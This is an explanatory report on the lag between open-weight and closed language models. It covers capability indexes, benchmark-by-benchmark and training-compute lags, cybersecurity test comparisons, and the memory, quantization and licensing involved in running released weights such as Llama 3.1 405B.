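No single test shows how far an open-weight model trails a closed one, because it can match the closed model at arithmetic and trail it badly at repairing software. Researchers have combined many tests into one score and compared the dates on which closed and open-weight models reached the same score. By this method, the best open-weight models have trailed by three to four months on average. In one table of scores, Llama 3.1 405B reached its level 71 days after the first closed model did, but open-weight developers had needed 16 months to pass the original GPT-4.

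### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. Chatbot Arena's formula predicts a vote from the ratings of two models. Theirs predicts a test score from the capability of a model and the difficulty of a benchmark:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
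- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, which here gives a score between 0% and 100%.

A benchmark separates models well only if its difficulty is close to their capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 125.6 would score 39%, and one with a capability of 128.1 would score 45%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope, the two models would score 5.0% and 6.4%, a difference that noise could easily hide.

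Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of all possible pairs, but two models don't need to have taken the same test, because other models link their results. The procedure has three steps:

1. The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts all the scores.
2. It adjusts these numbers to make the squared errors of the predictions as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.
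3. It fixes the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would change none of the predictions, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of the common-sense test WinoGrande at 0 and its slope at 1.

Epoch AI scales its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks. It also adjusts multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero, according to its *Included benchmarks*. This adjustment lowers GPT-4's score on MMLU from 86.4% to 82%.

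Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. By that rule, a model with an eight-point lead can complete tasks about three times as long.

Epoch AI fits all the results together, so new data can change the score of an old model. The original GPT-4 had 125.6 points in October 2025 and 126.0 in May 2026, but has 122 on its current page. Llama 2 70B has dropped from 116 to 106 since October 2025. Epoch AI has also changed its method, which now includes Bayesian modelling, according to its *Methodology*. Anyone calculating a lag should therefore take all the scores from the same edition of the index.

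### Lag and score gap

Imagine a chart with dates along the bottom and ECI scores up the side. One stepped line shows the best closed model at each date, and a lower one shows the best open-weight model. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines at a given score, and the score gap is the vertical distance on a given date. For an open-weight model with score s:

lag = its release date − the date on which a closed model first reached s

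The table gives both measures, calculated from the scores Epoch AI published in October 2025. The last column shows how far behind the best closed model each model was on the day it came out.

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag | Points behind the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 125.32 | GPT-4 (March 2023), 125.61 | 420 days | 2.34 |
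| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 July 2024 | 125.70 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.79 | 145 days | 4.30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 128.05 | GPT-4o (May 2024), 128.42 | 71 days | 1.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.71 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), 130.00 | 91 days | 7.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 132.34 | o1-preview, 134.62, and o1-mini, 136.75 | 105 days | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 137.97 | o1, 140.74 | 34 days | 2.77 |

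Open-weight models first passed GPT-4's score on 23 July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B and 70B came out. GPT-4 had been released on 14 March 2023, so the lag was 497 days, or 16 months. Measured at the 405B's own score, the lag was only 71 days, starting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

The two results differ so much because closed models had improved little in the meantime. The best closed score rose by only 2.8 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so once Meta had passed GPT-4, it was already close to the frontier. The 71-day lag doesn't show that Meta could reproduce every advance by a closed developer that quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini raised the best closed score by almost seven points, and no open-weight model reached that level until DeepSeek-R1, 130 days later.

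### Small differences in score, large differences in lag

DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B scored within 0.4 points of each other, but DeepSeek-V2 has a lag of 14 months and Llama 3.1 70B a lag of less than five, because GPT-4's score lies between theirs. DeepSeek-V2 scored just below GPT-4, so its lag counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023. The lag for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored just above GPT-4, counts from the release of Claude 3 Opus, the next closed model with a higher score. Llama 3.1 70B was still more points behind the best closed model at its release than DeepSeek-V2 had been, because Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet between the two.

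A missing score can have a similar effect. The October 2025 table has no score for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. If that model would have scored at least 125.7, the actual lag of Llama 3.1 70B was 260 days.

The scores aren't precise enough for such close comparisons. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, published in May 2026, run from 121.5 to 134.0 for the original GPT-4 and from 126.5 to 133.6 for Llama 3.1 405B. For its averages, Epoch AI therefore counts an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though its score was 0.3 points lower.

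The same rule reduces the lag of Llama 3.1 405B to zero. Epoch AI rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until o1-mini came out. A lag of 33 days is also defensible. The October table lists the 405B's base model separately, with 129.73 points, which is above GPT-4o and just below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Oddly, the base model scores higher than the instruct model, even though post-training raised Meta's own results. Epoch AI probably had results from different tests for the two. The May 2026 table gives both the same score, 129.05, again slightly above GPT-4o.

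It is unclear from the data whether Meta was zero, 33 or 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024, but all three estimates are less than three months.

Epoch AI's allowance for error also favours the model that is behind. An open-weight model with few test results has a wide uncertainty range, which makes it harder to show that it is significantly worse, so it can count as having caught up sooner than it would with more results.

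### The averages for 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

GPT-4's long lead barely affects this average. Epoch AI measured the horizontal distance at every score where both lines exist, so each point on the scale counts equally, however long developers took to gain it. The 16-month lag applies only at GPT-4's exact score. Just above that score, the lag is measured from Claude 3 Opus and drops to less than five months. A rough recalculation from the October table, without the allowance for error, gives an average of 3.8 months for scores between GPT-4's 125.6 and the 139.6 of an updated DeepSeek-R1. Lags below GPT-4's level are unknown because the table has no scores for older closed models.

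For its update in May 2026, Epoch AI changed the procedure:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the open-weight model with the highest score.
2. It compared this model with every earlier record holder, using bootstrap samples. To make one, Epoch AI draws at random from the benchmark results, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and fits the whole index again. Repeating this shows how much the scores depend on particular results.
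3. If the open-weight model beat a record holder in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up.
4. The lag for that day was the time since the latest date on which the open-weight model had caught up with the best model.

The average lag was four months. Epoch AI counted a model as having caught up if it won in 5% of the samples. If it had required a higher score instead, the average lag would have been six months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

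The individual scores are consistent with the stricter figure. At the end of May, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 151.6 points. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released 191 days, or just over six months, earlier. The best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159.4 points.

Epoch AI describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger than the earlier one, but this is weak evidence of a change because the two averages were calculated differently. The 2025 average gives equal weight to each point on the scale, while the 2026 average gives equal weight to each day. An average over days includes the wait for the next open-weight release, during which the lag keeps growing. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, but 129 days behind by the time Qwen2.5 72B overtook it.

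The lag also depends on how fast the frontier is moving:

lag ≈ score gap / rate of improvement of closed models

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' rate of improvement roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale, or from about 8 to 15 ECI points a year. An eight-point gap would take about a year to close at the slower rate and about six months at the faster one. The date and size of the change are tentative, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

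### The choice of index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes two combined scores. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of current tests. The present version uses nine, covering knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its Progress Index uses item response theory, the same family of methods from educational testing as the ECI, according to the company's *AI Trends*.

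In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026), the GitHub user yaroslavvb calculated lags from an earlier version of the Intelligence Index. The longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3, because Claude 3 Opus had reached the same level on that index in March 2024. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, however, DeepSeek-V3 is 5.6 points above Claude 3 Opus, and no closed model exceeded DeepSeek-V3's score until September 2024, which makes the lag 3.5 months.

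The difficulty of the tests probably explains much of this difference. The Intelligence Index averages tests that are hard for today's models, and models from 2024 score close to zero on many of them. A real difference in capability therefore produces only a small difference in score, as in the example of the benchmark with a difficulty of 155. The ECI also includes older and easier tests on which these models differ more. According to the calculation's notes, the ranking of 2023 models is noisy, and yaroslavvb removed one model, Solar Mini, by hand because the index had placed it above Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, which were stronger.

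Matching DeepSeek-V3 to Claude 3 Opus probably overstates the lag, because in DeepSeek's own tests the model beat the newer GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, though it lost on factual recall in English. But 3.5 months may be too short. Cloutier and colleagues scored DeepSeek-V3 just below GPT-4o in their rerun, which would make the lag at least seven months.

The indexes agree better on recent models, for which the hard tests are more informative. The Intelligence Index gives lags of about 2 to 3.5 months for the leading open-weight releases of the first half of 2026. GLM-5.2, the best of them in June, scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

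In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index to measure lags from 2024 to December 2026. He found a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, the same as the ECI result. Both lags are measured from the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The agreement is reassuring because different organisations calculate the two indexes.

For DeepSeek-R1, the same two indexes give different lags. Raschka gives 130 days, which goes back to the release of o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. In the October 2025 ECI table, R1 is 1.2 points above o1-mini, so its lag is measured from the release of the full o1 in December and is only 34 days. Two indexes of the same kind can therefore differ by three months if a model's score is close to an earlier record holder's.

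On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model on the Progress Index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. That gap can't be compared with Epoch AI's gap of eight points because the scales differ.

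### Unreleased models and inflated scores

All these calculations use public release dates. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI says that they don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Their true lead may therefore be longer than the measured lag. Open-weight developers also have their models before release, which offsets part of this difference, but a closed developer can withhold a model indefinitely, which a developer that publishes its best models can't do.

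Epoch AI says its figures may also understate the lag because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. This may be because developers of open models work harder to raise scores on public benchmarks. For older models, the index relies partly on scores reported by developers, which Epoch AI supplements with its own tests and independent rankings to limit the effect of cherry-picking.

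Even modest inflation could matter for the comparison with GPT-4, because closed scores rose so slowly in that period. The lag of Llama 3.1 405B in the October 2025 table changes as follows if its true score was lower:

| True score of Llama 3.1 405B | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| As listed (128.05) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 71 days |
| 1 point lower | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 105 days |
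| 2 points lower | Claude 3 Opus | 145 days |
| 2.5 points lower | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 497 days |

An error of 2.5 points is barely within the model's uncertainty range for May 2026. An error that large is unlikely because the model scored nearly the same as GPT-4o on LiveBench.

A single score also hides differences between abilities. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o are less than half a point apart on the ECI, but Llama was 14 percentage points behind on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing software. Ho and colleagues found similar imbalances among closed models. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall scores predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The lag in particular skills could therefore be much longer than the 71 days in the combined score. Epoch AI's earlier November 2024 report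 compared models one test at a time.

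## The lag calculated test by test and from training compute

Epoch AI published its first estimate of the lag in November 2024, a year before it had a combined index. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, a report led by Ben Cottier, compared models on one test at a time and put the lag at about a year, more than three times the average that Epoch AI later got from the combined index. Other researchers have since timed the lag on 17 tests at once and on particular skills such as hacking, and found lags of 4 to 10 months for the open-weight models of 2026.

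### Epoch AI's estimate of one year

Time magazine reported that the researchers examined hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the best open-weight and closed models on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and separately compared how much compute developers used for training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on the governance of open-weight models, gives the lag on the tests as about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023.

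This range exists partly because open-weight models matched GPT-4 on different tests at different times. According to developers' own scores, Mixtral 8x22B matched GPT-4 on MATH within 13 months, but no open-weight model matched GPT-4 on MMLU until Llama 3.1 405B came out.

GPT-4's year at the top of Epoch AI's index was also exceptional. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. In late 2024, much of the available history consisted of attempts to catch up with GPT-4, but GPT-4's level has little weight in the index's later average. This probably explains much of the difference between the one-year lag estimated then and the later average of three and a half months.

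Epoch AI expected the gap to shrink, and Time named Meta's next model, Llama 4, as a likely reason. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in July 2024 that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry. DeepSeek narrowed the gap instead, releasing V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Meta released Llama 4's weights in April, and Özcan and colleagues write that the model fell short of expectations. Cloutier and colleagues write that one version, Llama 4 Maverick, ended the momentum R1 had given open-weight models.

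### The lag in training compute

The lag can also be measured in compute, as the time between the first closed model trained with a given number of operations and the first open-weight model trained with as many. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), a paper on an earlier family of open-weight models, put this lag at about 18 months and found that it was not widening.

At GPT-4's level, the lag in training compute was 16 months, the same as the lag in capability. Llama 3.1 405B was apparently the first open-weight model to exceed Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-4's training compute. But if OpenAI used less than 30% of that estimate, Llama 3 70B had already caught up in compute by April 2024, after 13 months. If OpenAI used more than 1.8 times the estimate, even the 405B model was trained with less compute than GPT-4.

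The two lags agree for Meta because it matched GPT-4 with a similar amount of compute, but they differ for DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Mistral Large 2, as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and gives the model's November 2024 version a capability score of 128.5. DeepSeek-V3 came out a month later and scored 132.3 with about a sixth of the compute. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek was therefore still far behind GPT-4 in training compute, even though it had overtaken both GPT-4 and GPT-4o in capability.

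Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* also distinguishes scale from performance. It lists Mistral Large 2 and Nemotron-4 340B among the models of GPT-4's scale, but names only Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 as the first downloadable models with performance comparable to GPT-4's.

Compute and capability diverge because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same number of operations. Suppose that capability depends on training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, and that both grow exponentially. If open-weight developers are L_C months behind in compute and L_A months behind in methods, their lag in capability is a weighted average of the two:

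L = (g_C · L_C + g_A · L_A) / (g_C + g_A)

Here g_C and g_A are the logarithmic growth rates of compute and efficiency. If compute quadruples every year and efficiency triples, the rates are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10. An 18-month lag in compute then produces a 10-month lag in capability if open-weight developers learn new methods as soon as closed ones do. If they learn them six months late, the lag in capability is almost 13 months. A developer with better methods than its closed rivals has a negative L_A, which shortens the lag further. Distillation can also shorten it, because the developer benefits from compute that somebody else paid for.

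The lag calculated from training compute seems to have become much longer than the lag in test results. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. If compute quadruples every year, a tenfold difference corresponds to 20 months of growth. Yet the best open-weight models were about four months behind on the combined index in early 2026. The comparison is rough because a company's spending covers far more than its largest training run.

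### Timing every five points

In May 2026 the team behind WeirdML, a programming benchmark, published a more detailed calculation of the lag on individual tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, of which nine are public and eight are wholly or partly private, and follows these steps:

1. The team set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every five percentage points.
2. For each threshold, it started a clock when the first closed model reached it and stopped the clock when the first open-weight model did.
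3. It discarded the result if a model missing from the benchmark would probably have changed it much. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the team overruled some of them, always to keep a result that Claude had rejected.
4. If the same two models were first at several thresholds of a benchmark, it counted them only once.
5. It dated each lag by the release of the open-weight model and drew smoothed curves through the results, of which there were about 110.

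For example, o1-preview was the first model to cross several thresholds, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

It is less obvious which date this lag belongs to. It is a backward-looking lag if assigned to January 2025, when it measures how old the closed model was whose level R1 had just reached. It could also be assigned to September 2024 as a forward-looking lag, meaning the time open-weight developers would need to match the best closed model of that day.

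Policymakers and companies usually want to know the forward-looking lag, but nobody can calculate it for today's models. Suppose that closed models crossed ten thresholds six months ago, and that open-weight models have since crossed four of them after an average of three months. That average understates the lag, because each of the other six will take more than six months. The team therefore used the backward-looking version, which treats old and new releases alike.

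This version has its own weakness, because it counts a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. If open-weight developers stopped making progress, it would record no new lags, whereas Epoch AI's day-by-day average would keep rising.

The method also tends to produce longer lags than a comparison at a model's own score. An open-weight model can cross several thresholds at once, with a very different lag at each. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 crossed a threshold on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 about ten months after the frontier did, though the model was less than ten months behind the frontier. A threshold study could likewise count both of Llama 3.1 405B's lags on the combined index, which were 497 days at GPT-4's level and 71 days at its own.

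### Why the lag is longer on private tests

The best open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks in May 2026, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The two sets have no benchmark in common, so a fault in one benchmark can't explain the shared trend. When the team repeated the calculation with only Chinese open-weight models, the results after July 2024 barely changed, but the earlier lags became notably longer, which means that developers outside China were keeping the lag down until Llama 3.1.

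The lag is longer on private tests, probably because open-weight developers prepare their models for public ones. The team suspects that the lag is longer still in ordinary work, because even private benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also convenient to train on. The team calls this speculation, and its data cannot test it.

Faulty hosting could also lengthen the lag on private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to store data. Some of these companies may run a model with bugs that slightly lower its scores, and testers may not notice. Developers of closed models could also have an unfair advantage on some private tests. OpenAI sponsored the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to some of it, and the servers of closed-model developers have processed ARC-AGI's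 questions during testing.

Lucky scores could distort the lag on both kinds of test. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored above its true level, and testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky score. If five closed models are equally good and each score has a standard error of two points, the highest score will on average be 2.3 points too high, while a single open-weight model's score will on average be accurate. On a benchmark where the best closed score rises by two points a month, closed models would seem to cross the threshold about a month early, which would lengthen the measured lag by the same amount.

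The private tests also differ from the public ones in subject. The lag was longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the data don't show whether the subject or the secrecy matters more. Nobody knows how large these distortions are, but they would have to add about four months to account for the entire difference. That seems like a lot, so preparation for public tests probably explains at least some of the difference.

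### How long it took to match GPT-4 and o1 on WeirdML

WeirdML is one of the private benchmarks. A model writes Python programs to solve 19 unusual machine-learning problems, which require it to understand unfamiliar data. The best of five attempts counts in each run. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis of this benchmark alone, found that Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4. The comparison uses GPT-4 (June 2023), the earliest version still available that could take in enough text, and the lag from that version's release was 13 months.

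DeepSeek does worse in this analysis than in most others. Neither R1 nor the improved version of May 2025 matched o1-preview on WeirdML. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 roughly caught up with DeepSeek but did not surpass it. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open-weight model had matched it on this test.

On other tests, open-weight models caught up sooner. R1 passed o1-preview on Epoch AI's combined index after 4.3 months. On tests that included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Cloutier and colleagues found R1 12.1 points behind o1 and concluded that R1's May 2025 version closed this gap after 8.5 months. Open-weight developers therefore took 4.3 months, 8.5 months or more than 11 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, depending on the tests. R1's training, which rewarded correct answers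 to checkable problems, probably helped it more in mathematics than on unfamiliar programming tasks.

### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the lag by finding the closed model whose results are most similar to an open-weight model's. The table shows its findings from July 2026, published in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

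| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on a simulated company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months earlier |

The 70 short tasks range from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that usually require more than ten years of experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at every task. The network test is a 32-step attack on about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

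The longer lag on the network fits the results of other tests with many steps, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so its results probably underestimate what they can do slightly.

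Both lags are shorter than most of those AISI measured in its internal tests in 2025, when open-weight models released between January and September trailed by 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI got a similar figure to AISI's using a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning, which uses 60 photographs of people's progress in assembling IKEA furniture.

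In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest improvements in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2's closest matches are from before that jump, and AISI warned that its results do not predict whether future open-weight models will match those gains. Because these figures compare open-weight models with earlier closed ones, they would not show a long delay in matching the April models until later.

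### Whether the lag has shrunk

The clearest evidence for a steady decline in the lag comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they used tests typical of the time to measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, it took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the lag halves with each era.

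The first halving is doubtful because it depends on their claim that no open-weight model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until Llama 3.1 405B almost 17 months later. Mixtral 8x7B roughly matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in December 2023, and counting that model instead would make the first lag about nine months, hardly longer than the second.

Closed developers have also sped up their releases, so open-weight developers now catch up in fewer months but not in fewer releases. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading closed developers released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. At those rates, even if the lags they calculate are right, closed developers released two or three models in each era before an open-weight model matched the first one. For GPT-5.2, the number was between three and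 four.

Closed developers could also have made the lag look shorter by spending more time on safety tests before each release. Cloutier and colleagues reject this explanation for the decline because GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, while they estimate a delay of 114 days for a recent Claude model.

The trend also depends on the choice of test. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index had been shrinking since mid-2024, and that a straight line through the results would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Across all 18 of the company's measures, however, Dborin found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other measures. Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model was still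 93 days behind on the company's Progress Index.

Some of the disagreement comes from different starting points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the gap has narrowed since January 2025, whereas the threshold study found that it has grown. The safety report's first example is R1, so its comparison effectively starts just before R1 came out, while the threshold study's lowest point is R1's release. Both findings can be true if the lag is shorter than in late 2024 but longer than it was at R1's release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a narrowing, to between four and eight months, but over two years. In February 2026 the newsletter Interconnects, which supports open models, put the lag at about six months and called it steady. Its author had expected the gap to grow because the top American companies have so many more resources.

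These results suggest one large drop in the lag between mid-2024 and January 2025, with no clear trend since. The lag has shortened in coding and on AISI's cybersecurity tests but lengthened on the private benchmarks. The large drop may have occurred more because GPT-4's lead was exceptional than because open-weight developers worked faster. Anthropic, a closed developer, also needed about a year to overtake GPT-4. On Epoch AI's index, Meta did so 145 days after Anthropic, or just under five months, which is about the same as Dborin's average lag for the following two years.

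## How released weights spread

When a developer releases the weights of a strong model, others can use it without paying to train their own. Running it still costs money, and few people own the hardware needed for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, so most use smaller models, compressed versions or rented servers.

### Cheaper training and free weights

AI capabilities would spread even if nobody released any weights, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how spending turns into performance. A developer spends i dollars on b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Combining the two gives:

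p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model each year, so the leaders move ahead too (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition every nine months. If both rates applied to language models, the cost of matching a given model would fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At that rate, the cost of matching it would have fallen from $100 million to about $18 million sixteen months later, when Llama 3.1 405B came out, and would reach $1 million in a little over three and a half years.

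In Pilz and colleagues' main example, a large company reaches a new capability first, followed by a smaller company and then an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company has moved on to more advanced capabilities. The large company's lead grows if it raises its budget faster than the others, and shrinks if models approach a level of performance beyond which improvement is of little use.

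The example assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption and discuss the release of weights, with Llama 2 as an example. If p_open is the performance of the best open-weight model, someone with a training budget of i has access to:

max( f_a(f_h(i)), p_open )

When a model's weights are released, people who could not afford to train such a model get access to its capabilities all at once rather than gradually. The leading companies gain much less, because they already have models that are as good or better. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore how long everyone else waits for their own copy of a model as good as the ones the leaders already had.

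### Memory at 16, 8 and 4 bits

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its weights in fast memory:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantization compresses them to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy.

| Bits per parameter | Llama 3.1 405B | Hardware for the 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | Hardware for the 70B |
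|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 810 GB | Two servers with eight H100 chips each | 140 GB | Two H100s |
| 8 | 405 GB | One server with eight H100s | 70 GB | One H100, with little room to spare |
| 4 | 203 GB | Four H100s | 35 GB | Two 24 GB gaming cards |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. The newer H200 has 141 GB, so a single server with eight H200s can hold the 405B at 16 bits. The 4-bit figures are slightly too low in practice, because common formats store some weights more precisely. The hardware vendor D-Central lists about 240 GB for the 405B and 40 GB for the 70B. Some ordinary computers can run the smaller model. Willison had run an earlier 70B model on a Mac with 64 GB.

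The text being processed also takes up memory. According to ApX, a website with a hardware calculator, the 405B's key-value cache uses 504 kilobytes per token, so a text of 128,000 tokens adds 66 GB, which is most of an H100's memory.

Quantization stores each weight as a low-precision number q and multiplies it by a scaling factor s, which many weights share:

w ≈ s · q

With 4 bits, q can take only 16 values. If one number in a group is very large, s must be large too, and the small numbers in the group round to zero. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes this problem in Meta's 8-bit version of the 405B, which also compresses the intermediate results of the calculation. Tokens such as dates produced very large values, and the model occasionally gave corrupted answers even though its benchmark scores stayed high.

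Meta capped the scaling factors and calculated a separate one for each row of a matrix. It left the first and last layers and all the attention weights at 16 bits, so its 8-bit version takes up somewhat more than 405 GB. Meta had a reward model score 100,000 answers from the 8-bit and 16-bit versions and found almost no difference in the scores. The 8-bit version processed prompts up to 50% faster than the 16-bit version on two servers.

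### Rented servers and adapted versions

Most people who want to use Llama 3.1 405B rent access to it. Meta acknowledged that the model is challenging for the average developer to run, and announced more than 25 partners with services ready on the day of release, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. ApX lists access at $4 per million tokens. A server with eight H100s would cost $16 an hour at the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed for similar hardware, so renting one is cheaper only for someone who processes more than four million tokens an hour.

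Like OpenAI, a host can record what its customers write and refuse to serve some of them. But customers of an open-weight model can switch to another host and get the same model, which puts downward pressure on prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the cheapest GPT-4-class model now costs about a sixtieth of what one did 45 months earlier, though the exact rate is doubtful because GPT-4 had been out for only about 42 months by then. In August 2026, however, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

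People with a copy of the weights can also adapt the model. Retraining all of it takes many chips, so they often use low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

In Llama 3.1 405B, a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns has 268 million weights. If the adapter's matrix B has 16 columns and its matrix A has 16 rows, together they have 524,000 weights, or 0.2% as many. Someone who trains an adapter can share it as a small file, which other people add to their own copy of the model. Meta's examples of adapted Llama models include one that helps doctors make clinical decisions.

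Other groups specialize in compressing and converting models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed the download records of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that three such groups accounted for more than 22% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

### Llama's licence and two of its users

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, which Hugging Face reproduces in full, lets people use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. It comes with several conditions:

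- Anyone who distributes the model, or a product that contains it, must display the words "Built with Llama".
- Developers may train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama".
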